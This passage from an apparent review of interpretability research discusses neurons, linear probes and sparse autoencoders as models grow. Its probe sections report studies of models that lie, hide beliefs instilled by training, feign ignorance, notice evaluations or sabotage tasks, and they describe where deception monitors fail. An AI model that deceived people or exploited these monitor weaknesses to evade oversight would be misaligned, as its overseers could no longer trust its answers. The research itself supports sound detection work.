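Here r is the residual stream as the MLP reads it, and g and u are the neuron's weight vectors. SiLU stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs and passes large positive ones through almost unchanged, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor can be positive or negative. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector w by its activation a and adds the result to the residual stream. Strongly positive and strongly negative activations push the model in opposite directions, often in response to quite different text. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles and counts them separately.

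In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% had two related functions, and Cammarata's team could not yet understand about 2–4%. Neurons looked far less interpretable in the 2023 results. Besides the 1.7% from GPT-2 XL, Cammarata points to the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

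Much of the difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixtures by recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect things related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but one who had followed its training could explain each step. Cammarata argues that an understandable history matters more than a tidy label, since a neuron with related meanings still gives useful information about what the model is doing. A sceptic could reply that almost any two things can be related through enough intermediate steps.

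Cammarata does not put much weight on the 90% figure, which changes with the layer, how broadly a "job" is defined, and how weak an activation still counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also activates weakly for other sea voyages and steam engines. The tool was also sometimes wrong. It reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it examined only the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word. In small samples that the team studied more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

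None of this isolates the effect of size. GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B also differ in age, architecture and training data, and Cammarata's team had better tools. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, which suggests that neurons don't become uninterpretable at the largest sizes. But if the results are about the same at every size, then size has little effect on the typical neuron, as with the retrained image models. That also seems to conflict with the less selective majority of neurons that Dravid and colleagues found in models of up to 30 billion parameters, about the size of Qwen3-32B. The measures may explain the conflict, since a statistical measure could class a neuron for "iy" and its offshoots as unselective while Cammarata's classes it as having a single function.

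*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion and also from Goodfire, uses tests where the essay relied on personal judgement. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero at every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations in its top or bottom 3%, so a description that covers only strong activations can still capture most of what the neuron does.

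They then grouped each neuron's activations into modes by which other parts of the network caused and used them. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

In the last step, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

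- A judge model that read only the description could tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage, as opposed to random text, with 95% accuracy.
- When they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage that came from switching the neuron off.
- A model could use the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

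The second test improves on the 2023 correlation score because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the network uses from the neuron. The first test is easier than it sounds. If a neuron fired in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the judge would raise about 50 false alarms for each true detection. All three tests used a single model, so they can't show a trend with size.

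Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, the AI company that develops Claude, reached similar conclusions by a different route. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the authorship of a Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires does not include the name.

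In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still have several meanings, adding one concept in one text and a different one in another. But someone explaining a particular output only needs to know which concept the neuron adds there. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them, so a researcher need not reinterpret a neuron at every layer.

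Shone and Dunlap's work on facts is more relevant to large models. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Earlier researchers had taken this as a sign that facts are spread across the network and hard to interpret, but Shone and Dunlap found that each neuron involved was interpretable and generally represented a concept related to the fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks in models with public parameters. Neurons chosen using their descriptions and outputs usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model through extra training.

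If neurons are this readable, superposition must either play a smaller role or occur elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that it occurs in the residual stream, where compression is most needed, with little or none among the neurons.

### How many neurons a token needs

Readable neurons help less if every prediction depends on a huge number of them. Tigges and colleagues found that a model needed only 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they tested only one model. In November 2026, researchers who post on the forum LessWrong as inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). They kept the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within that limit.

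Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through every neuron. In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed for each token fell with size. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the total number of neurons grew 36-fold while the share fell by less than half.

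The endpoints give a growth rate for each family. If the number of neurons needed, n, grows as a power of the number of parameters P, the exponent is

a = ln(n₂/n₁) / ln(P₂/P₁),

where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the smallest and largest models. For Gemma 3 this is ln 20.5 / ln 100 = 0.66.

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed | Exponent |
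|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 0.57 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 0.43 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 0.24 |

At these rates, doubling the size of a Gemma 3 model raises the number of neurons per token by 58%, and doubling a Granite model raises it by 18%. All four exponents are between 0 and 1, so the number rises more slowly than the parameter count. The exact values are less reliable because each comes from only two models and uses the rounded sizes in their names, and the lowest exponents belong to the families with the narrowest size ranges. The number also differs considerably between families, even at similar sizes. Granite's 8-billion-parameter model needs about 60% more neurons per token than OLMo's 7-billion-parameter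 model.

Part of the rise may come from the way inneratom-ai set the limit. Larger models predict text better, so 2.9% of their loss is a smaller amount. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one a loss of 2, the limits are 0.087 and 0.058, so the large model has to stay closer to its original behaviour. A fixed absolute limit would probably give lower exponents, but the way the limit was set is unlikely to account for a 20-fold increase.

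The measurements are also in some tension with those of Dravid and colleagues. Gemma 3's neurons increased 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, close to the range they covered. If their exponents held for Gemma, which they did not test, its shared and highly selective neurons would have increased 6- to 12-fold, but the number of neurons needed per token rose 20-fold. A growing share of the neurons a token needs would then have to come from the less selective ones.

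These results don't contradict Cammarata's 90%, despite inneratom-ai's title. A model's neurons can be very readable, each with one job, even if a prediction relies on a vast number of them. But the more neurons a prediction relies on, the longer a complete account of it gets. At ten words per neuron, an account of a single token would take about 140,000 words in the smallest Gemma 3 model and nearly 3 million in the largest. Answering a narrower question, such as why a model chose "is" over "are", takes far fewer neurons, because most of them contribute equally to both answers.

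### Routers and test text

The mixture-of-experts results need separate treatment because Tigges and colleagues left some neurons out. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they did not change the shared expert, which handles every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert's neurons, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than the headline 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the requirement to 12%, still a smaller share than any Gemma 3 model needed. Of two mixture-of-experts models in the Granite family, the larger needed more neurons per token, mostly because it has more layers.

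A second problem is that expert neurons can appear more selective than they are. Suppose a neuron would respond to many kinds of word, but the router only sends its expert tokens from computer code. All of the neuron's strongest activations will then come from code, so it will seem to respond only to code. To test this, inneratom-ai took two mixture-of-experts models and used k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar items, instead of the router to sort the same tokens. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting.

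This affects comparisons between models more than descriptions of neurons. If the router always does the sorting, a description of the neuron as a code specialist will be accurate whenever the model runs. But a researcher who compared a small dense model with a large mixture-of-experts model could mistake the effect of the router for an effect of size. The objection may not apply to Goodfire's model, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it. inneratom-ai have not yet run the check there. The objection doesn't apply to Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, because that model is dense. A labelling study that inneratom-ai plan to publish will test the 90% figure directly.

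The choice of text matters in both dense and mixture-of-experts models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another LessWrong post, praised the Goodfire work but asked which texts it was based on. Researchers want to read networks largely to anticipate behaviour in untested situations, and a description that works on ordinary text might fail there. The post lists harder material: patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to make models malfunction, system prompts and attempts to get round a model's safety training. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would. Goodfire has not commented on this post or on the one from inneratom-ai, which openly invited the company to object.

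The objection bears on size because sparsity tests average the loss over many tokens, so a neuron that matters only in rare situations has almost no effect on the result. Dravid and colleagues found that neurons shared across models become more specialised as models grow. A test on everyday text could therefore miss more of what a large model has learned than of what a small one has, and the 2.9% would look the same in both.

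## Reading a known concept with a linear probe

Researchers using a linear probe choose a concept, such as "this statement is false", and look for it anywhere in a layer, whereas those studying neurons start with a part of the network. Most studies find that probes become more accurate as the model being studied grows, and in 2026 two researchers published a formula for how quickly accuracy improves.

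### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations separate true statements from false ones. The researcher labels examples of both, such as the false statement "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", then runs the model on each one and records the residual stream at one layer and one token, often the last. This gives one vector x per example.

The probe consists of a list of weights w, one for each number in x, and an offset b. It gives each example a score:

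s = w·x + b.

Training means choosing w and b so that true statements score high and false ones score low. The usual method, logistic regression, converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b to fit the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. A simpler method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the difference as w. Both rely on the network representing truth as a direction, which is plausible on theoretical grounds but not guaranteed.

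The researcher then scores examples the probe was not trained on. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If three true statements score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false ones score 0.9, −0.2 and −1.0, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine pairs. The AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89, and the probe error, 1 minus AUROC, is 0.11.

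AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples. A monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and researchers often measure its performance by balanced accuracy. For a lie detector, this is the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures. A probe can rank examples well and still have poor balanced accuracy if its threshold is in the wrong place.

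In comparisons between models of different sizes, reporting each model's best layer can favor deeper models, as Gröger and colleagues found for comparisons of representations. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) guards against this by probing twelve evenly spaced layers in every model, whatever its depth, and choosing the layer on different data from the data used to score it. Reporting the best layer instead would have inflated accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, and on most tasks the inflation was no greater in deeper models. The choice of layer therefore did not produce the trend with size in that study.

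### The truth direction in Llama 2

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found an early sign that size matters. They compared versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To avoid confusing what a model knows with how it stores it, they used only simple statements the models very likely understood, such as ones comparing two numbers, naming the country a city is in, or translating a Spanish word.

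Before training any probes, Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations along the two directions in which the activations varied most. In the 7B model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained the token "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions. In the 70B model, both types separated in the same direction. They concluded that small models represent surface features, while larger ones also represent more abstract concepts, possibly including truth.

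Probes for the 13B and 70B models generally worked on topics they had not seen in training. For example, probes trained on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. Truth also differed from how likely the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, though it makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the true and false statements.

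Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models used the direction. They added it to the activations for false statements and measured how far the model moved towards calling them true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model was as confident as it was for a real true statement. With a logistic regression probe trained on cities, the effect on Spanish translations was 0.13 in the 13B model and 0.55 in the 70B model. With the difference between averages instead, it was 0.77 in the 13B model and 0.58 in the 70B model. So the 13B model had a usable truth direction, but logistic regression was worse at finding it than the difference between averages. Part of an apparent effect of size can come from the method of fitting the probe.

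### A formula for probe error

Three models are too few to show how fast probes improve. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured this on 20 models from five families. They first found that publicly available safety datasets were unsuitable. On many of them, a probe scored almost perfectly after 32 labelled examples, because individual words revealed the label. Others ran out of examples while the probe was still improving.

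Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets, each with up to a million training examples. The examples come in minimal pairs, meaning two examples that differ only in the part that decides the label.

| Dataset | What differs within a pair |
|---|---|
| Truth | The answer in a factual statement, such as which military service a person belonged to |
| Sycophancy | Whether the user's claim, which the assistant agrees with, is true or false |
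| Policy violation | The rule that appears next to the same piece of content |
| General harm | A few words that make a request harmful or harmless, such as "twenty pound" notes or "stage money" |
| Jailbreak | The same kind of request, inside text designed to get round a model's safety training |
| Prompt injection | The same kind of request, hidden in data that an AI agent reads, such as an email |

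All 20 are base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. They have between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Wu and Wei trained a simple probe that reads the last token at one layer, and a larger one, called CC++, that reads every layer at every token and uses the highest smoothed score. On a 7B model, the simple probe has 3,584 weights and CC++ has 100,352.

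With a million labels, the CC++ probe's error on the truth dataset fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. The results lie close to a power law:

E(N) = A·N^(−α), with A = 0.15 and α = 0.22.

N is the number of parameters in billions, so A is the predicted error for a model with 1 billion parameters. At 72 billion, the formula gives 0.15 × 72^(−0.22) = 0.0585, close to the measured 0.056. At the measured error, the probe would rank a false statement above a true one in about one pair in 18. Each doubling of the number of parameters reduces the error by about 14%, so halving the error takes about 23 times as many parameters.

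The formula predicts an error of about 0.033 for a model with 1,000 billion parameters. Nobody has tested this, and the model would be 14 times larger than any used in the fit. The uncertainty in α changes the result by only a few thousandths, but the line might not stay straight at that size. Wu and Wei tested predictions by fitting the formulas to a family's smaller models and predicting the next size up. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%, but being off by 0.02 is a lot when the predicted error is 0.033. Many of the largest models are also mixtures of experts, and Wu and Wei left open which parameter count to use for them. They found that such models behave like dense ones with a size between their active and total parameter counts, nearer the total.

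The other families also follow power laws, but with quite different slopes. The last column below is calculated from the effect of one doubling.

| Family | Sizes tested | Error after one doubling, relative to before | Error after a tenfold increase, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B to 9B | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 | E2B to 31B | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 72B | 0.86 | 0.60 |
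| OLMo 3 | 7B and 32B | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Ministral 3 | 3B to 14B | 0.93 | 0.79 |

A tenfold increase in model size would remove 60% of the error in Qwen3.5 but only 21% in Ministral 3. The two families with the steepest slopes have at most four sizes each, and OLMo 3 has only two, so a line always fits its results exactly. Still, the error fell with size in every combination of the six tasks and five families, for both kinds of probe. An engineer can therefore expect a larger model in the same family to be easier to probe, but can't use another family's results to estimate how much easier.

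Larger models also need fewer labels. Wu and Wei added a second formula for the error after training on D labels:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B/(B + D√N), with B = 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on truth.

With no labels, the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5, which is chance. As labels accumulate, the error falls towards the floor E(N). It gets halfway there after B/√N labels, so a model 100 times larger needs a tenth as many. The formula gives these errors for three of the Qwen2.5 models:

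| Labels | 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

These figures are rough, since the formula's predictions were off by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at worst. The formula also understates how much model size reduces the need for labels. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the smallest needed 8,200 labels to get halfway and the largest needed 240, while the shared formula gives about 4,800 and 400.

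Most people use models that have been trained further after pretraining. With the simple probe, Wu and Wei found a slightly steeper slope for the assistant versions of Qwen2.5 (α = 0.30) than for the base models (α = 0.27), and lower error at every size. But they made this comparison on only one of the six tasks, and post-trained models from the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 families had slightly more error than the Qwen3.5 base models' line predicted.

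### The same trend in other studies

Probes for deception also improve as models grow. Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026), in *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, tested 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters and found that AUROC rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in size. Wu and Wei found similar gains in AUROC for Qwen2.5, about 0.07 from 0.5 to 5 billion parameters and about 0.04 from 7.2 to 72 billion. The gain has to shrink eventually, because AUROC cannot exceed 1.

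Which layers a probe reads can matter more than the model's size. Nordby and colleagues found that the direction for deception rotates gradually from one layer to the next, and that the best layer varies between models and tasks. On one test, in which models under pressure give answers that contradict what they know, combining probes from several layers raised AUROC by 78%, to 0.91. This implies that the single-layer probe scored about 0.51, which is close to chance.

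In *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), probes for deceptive arguments performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and were 70–80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion. Boxo and colleagues also counted the directions that carried the information by repeatedly finding a direction that a probe could use, removing it from the activations and looking for another. They found about 20 in a 3B model and nearly 100 in a 14B model. Deception is thus easier to detect in the larger model but harder to describe fully, because the information is spread across more directions.

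Size also makes it easier to read whether a model is processing a test. *Evaluation awareness* is the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, and it worries safety researchers because a model that notices a test might behave better than usual. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes on pairs of prompts that resembled tests or ordinary use, then applied them to 400 other prompts. Across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, AUROC moved further from the chance level of 0.5 as models grew. However, the main analysis left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, on the grounds that they may have seen some of the test material in training. Leaving them out makes the trend look more general than it is.

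A concept can become readable at a certain model size, with probe accuracy improving little in larger models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to read from Pythia models which item a prompt had paired with a queried item. Accuracy was near chance in the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and 0.65–0.71 in all those with at least 1 billion.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) found a similar pattern when it used probes to detect sabotage by AI agents. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family, while on the larger models most kinds of probe had similar scores. More training data kept improving the probes for the three largest models, up to the full 153,000 examples. Under Wu and Wei's formula for truth probes, a 72B model's probe would have come close to its error floor with far fewer examples. This may be because Wu and Wei tested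 their probes on the same kind of data they trained them on, whereas *Telling FIBS* tested them on a separate set of sabotage tasks.

### Using a probe during training

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, tests whether better probes lead to more honest models. A probe screens answers for lies while a model is trained on judgements about which of two answers is better. Answers that pass go to a cheap reviewer, whom a plausible lie can fool, and flagged answers go to an expensive reviewer, who usually prefers the truth. Both reviewers are simulated.

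After training, Hollinsworth and colleagues measured undetected deception, the share of a model's answers that were deceptive and that the probe missed. When they set the probe to catch 99% of lies in the training data, this share fell from 34% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. They found a similar but noisier trend in Qwen models.

These figures are encouraging for the training method, but better probes explain only part of the drop. The probe's AUROC was above 0.98 at every size, which left little room for improvement. The larger models also had less undetected deception before the final stage of training began, and the method keeps the final model close to that starting point. The lies were also easy to detect, because the conversation always contained the information that exposed them.

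The results depended heavily on the data used to train the probe. When set to catch 90% of lies, probes trained on the same kind of conversations flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Hollinsworth and colleagues then tried probes trained on other datasets, including Marks and Tegmark's simple factual statements, and the rates rose to 3.7–14% for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen. At Qwen's rates, the expensive reviewer would have to read about half of the honest answers, which defeats the purpose of the probe.

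### Lies that come from training

In most of these studies, the model lies because a prompt tells or encourages it to. A developer would be more worried about a model that had learned to lie during training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested both cases. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so they first had to establish what their models believed.

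For prompted lies, they asked trivia questions and kept only those that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then told the same model to be honest or gave it a reason to lie. They tried four detectors on 31 models with 2 to 1,000 billion parameters:

- The Apollo probe reads activations while the model gives its answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied and reads the activation at its "yes" or "no".
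- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie and uses how probable the model makes "yes" and "no" for each.
- A second language model, acting as a judge, reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning.

All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Cooney and colleagues measured capability with a benchmark index, not parameter count, so their result is evidence about capability more than about size. The two can differ greatly. For example, the index ranks the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 below a 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model that reasons before answering.

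For lies that come from training, they made 13 models by further training two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One of these models assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender if she asks. The models wrote about the hidden belief in their reasoning, which gave Cooney and colleagues evidence that they really held it. The three detectors that don't read this reasoning did much worse on the models trained to lie:

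| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge still reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Thresholds account for some of the fall. The Apollo probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold using ordinary requests, and it worked badly on the new models. The training itself also seems to matter, because the Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when prompts produced the gender behaviour and did worse only when training had instilled it. The Apollo probe failed in both cases, so its problem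 may be the type of lie.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) introduced the Apollo probe and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the probe's threshold. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive answers caught fell to 73.2%.

None of this shows whether trained-in lies become easier or harder to detect as models grow, because all 13 models have 27 billion parameters. *Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026), a study of models that feign ignorance, suggests that such lies could become harder to detect. It found that larger models conceal knowledge better, and that classifiers trained to detect concealment do not reliably work on new topics or model designs.

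### When probes seem to get worse with size

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a case in which probes appeared to be less reliable on a larger model. Kumar trained deception probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and all the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary text. When the models answered in eight unusual styles, such as pirate talk, slang and sarcasm, average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4B model and to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, for the 27B model.

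The cause was narrow training data. Kumar added four of the styles to the training set and tested the probes on the other four. AUROC rose to 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model, so the larger model's activations had already contained the information. One possible explanation is that a larger model represents more properties of a text, which gives a probe trained on narrow data more misleading cues it could learn. However, Kumar repeated the training with varied styles on only two of the four model sizes. The original labels were also noisy: between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because the models sometimes answered correctly even when told to lie.

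Training data also had a large effect in other studies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the system prompt used to create the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight raised AUROC by 0.108, about as much as a hundredfold increase in model size would at the rate Nordby and colleagues found. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes monitoring Google's Gemini models had particular difficulty moving from short to long inputs, and designed new kinds of probe to handle this. Varied training data may therefore improve a monitor more than a larger subject model would.

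### Knowing more or storing it more legibly

A probe can be more accurate on a larger model for two reasons. The larger model may store the same information in a form that is easier to read, which would make it more interpretable in one sense, or it may have learned more facts. Wu and Wei's truth dataset includes facts such as which branch of the US military the choreographer Bruce Darnell served in. If a small model never learned that fact, no probe can find it in the activations, however clearly the model stores the facts it did learn.

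A simple calculation shows how much of the trend knowledge could explain. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts, and a probe reads those perfectly but gives everything else the same middling score. The probe then fails only when it compares two statements that the model knows nothing about, and in those cases it is right half the time. Its error is

E = (1 − k)²/2.

An error of 0.18 then corresponds to a model that knows 40% of the facts, and an error of 0.056 to one that knows 67%. Real probes don't work this neatly, but a rise from 40% to 67% is quite believable between models with 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, so greater knowledge alone could produce the whole improvement in probing for truth.

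Some of the evidence suggests that larger models also store concepts better. Wu and Wei's sycophancy dataset uses only facts that the assistant version of their smallest Qwen2.5 model judged correctly, and probe error still fell with size. The filter doesn't fully rule out differences in knowledge, because some of the small model's correct judgements may have been lucky guesses, and models from other families may not have known the same facts. Marks and Tegmark chose statements that even their smallest model should have understood, and still found a shared truth direction only in the larger ones. Cooney and colleagues tested each model only on questions it could answer, and detection still improved with capability. But more capable models may also be more consistent in following an instruction to lie, which would give the probe cleaner examples.

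Larger models are also better at recognising lies in general, which complicates comparing lie-detection probes across model sizes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues showed models a conversation and asked whether it contained a lie, without reading any activations. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98–0.99, Gemma-3-27B scored 0.46–0.80 depending on the type of lie and the prompt, and smaller models were near chance. A probe on a large model may therefore be reading the model's own judgement, and would improve whenever that judgement did.

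Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing each probe's accuracy with that of the model's own answers to the same questions. If both improved together, the gain would mostly come from the model learning more. If the probe caught up with the model's answers, the information would be getting easier to read. Someone who only needs a monitor can ignore the distinction, since a more accurate monitor is useful either way. But if extra knowledge explains most of the gain, the probe results are weak evidence about whether large models are easier to understand.

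### Concepts nobody labelled

Even a perfect linear probe finds only the concepts its labels describe, as do the sparse probes that Gurnee and colleagues used on neurons. Wu and Wei's formulas don't apply to a concept that nobody has thought of, because it has no labels to count. Researchers who probe chess networks face the same limit when they test only for ideas that players have already named.

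The labels are also limited by what people know. Marks and Tegmark could not tell whether their probes detected truth or a related property, such as what is commonly believed, because the two coincide for simple facts. If a model has learned a fact that most people get wrong, a probe that detected common belief would misclassify it, and researchers would notice only if they already knew the right answer.

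If larger models represent more features, a fixed set of probes covers a smaller share of them, even as each probe becomes more accurate.

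## How much of the activation sparse dictionaries explain as models grow

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a model's activations without labels, and it learns a dictionary of directions that may include concepts nobody thought to look for. They can also measure the share of the activation that these directions fail to account for, which they can't do with probes. This error falls as the dictionary grows but tends to rise as the model grows, and on current evidence the dictionary has to grow much faster than the model to keep the error constant.

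### Rebuilding an activation from a few latents

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x, a list of d numbers, and gives a score to each of n latents, where n is usually many times larger than d. A step called TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining score by that latent's direction and adds up the results:

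z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The columns of W_dec are the latents' directions, b is an offset, and x̂ is the reconstructed activation. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise the squared distance between x and x̂.

Suppose an activation is (2, 4) and a dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder scores each latent by its dot product with the activation, the scores are 2, 4 and 4.4. With k = 1, the encoder keeps only the highest-scoring latent, the third, and the decoder outputs 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52). The squared distance from the original is 0.64, which is 3.2% of the original's squared length of 20. For real dictionaries, researchers divide the average squared distance by the average squared distance they would get from always guessing the mean activation. An error of 0 is then a perfect reconstruction, and an error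 of 1 is no better than guessing the mean.

The task is hard because k is limited. Without the limit, any d independent directions could rebuild every activation exactly, and a researcher would learn nothing. Raising k lowers the error but lengthens the list of latents someone has to read to understand one token.

Earlier SAEs had no fixed k and penalized the total size of the scores, which also shrank the scores that mattered. Some newer designs, called JumpReLU SAEs, give each latent its own threshold instead. All designs can end up with dead latents, which never activate and waste space in the dictionary.

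### The GPT-4 dictionaries

Later work on the subject builds on *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024). Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture, including GPT-4 itself. The largest dictionary had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Dead latents had been a serious obstacle at this scale. In an earlier Anthropic dictionary, only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder and also trained dead latents to predict what the live ones had missed. Only 7% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead.

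They then fitted a formula for the error at GPT-4's layer as a function of n and k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k),

with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

A larger dictionary reduces the first term, which depends on n, but not the second, which depends only on k and acts as a floor. At k = 32, the exponent of n in the first term is −0.017 − 0.042 × ln 32 = −0.16, so doubling the dictionary removes 11% of that term, and halving the term takes a dictionary about 70 times larger. At k = 128, the exponent is −0.22, and halving the term takes a dictionary 23 times larger. The floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × ln 32) = 0.20 at k = 32 and 0.18 at k = 128.

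| Latents | Reducible error, k = 32 | Total error, k = 32 | Reducible error, k = 128 | Total error, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
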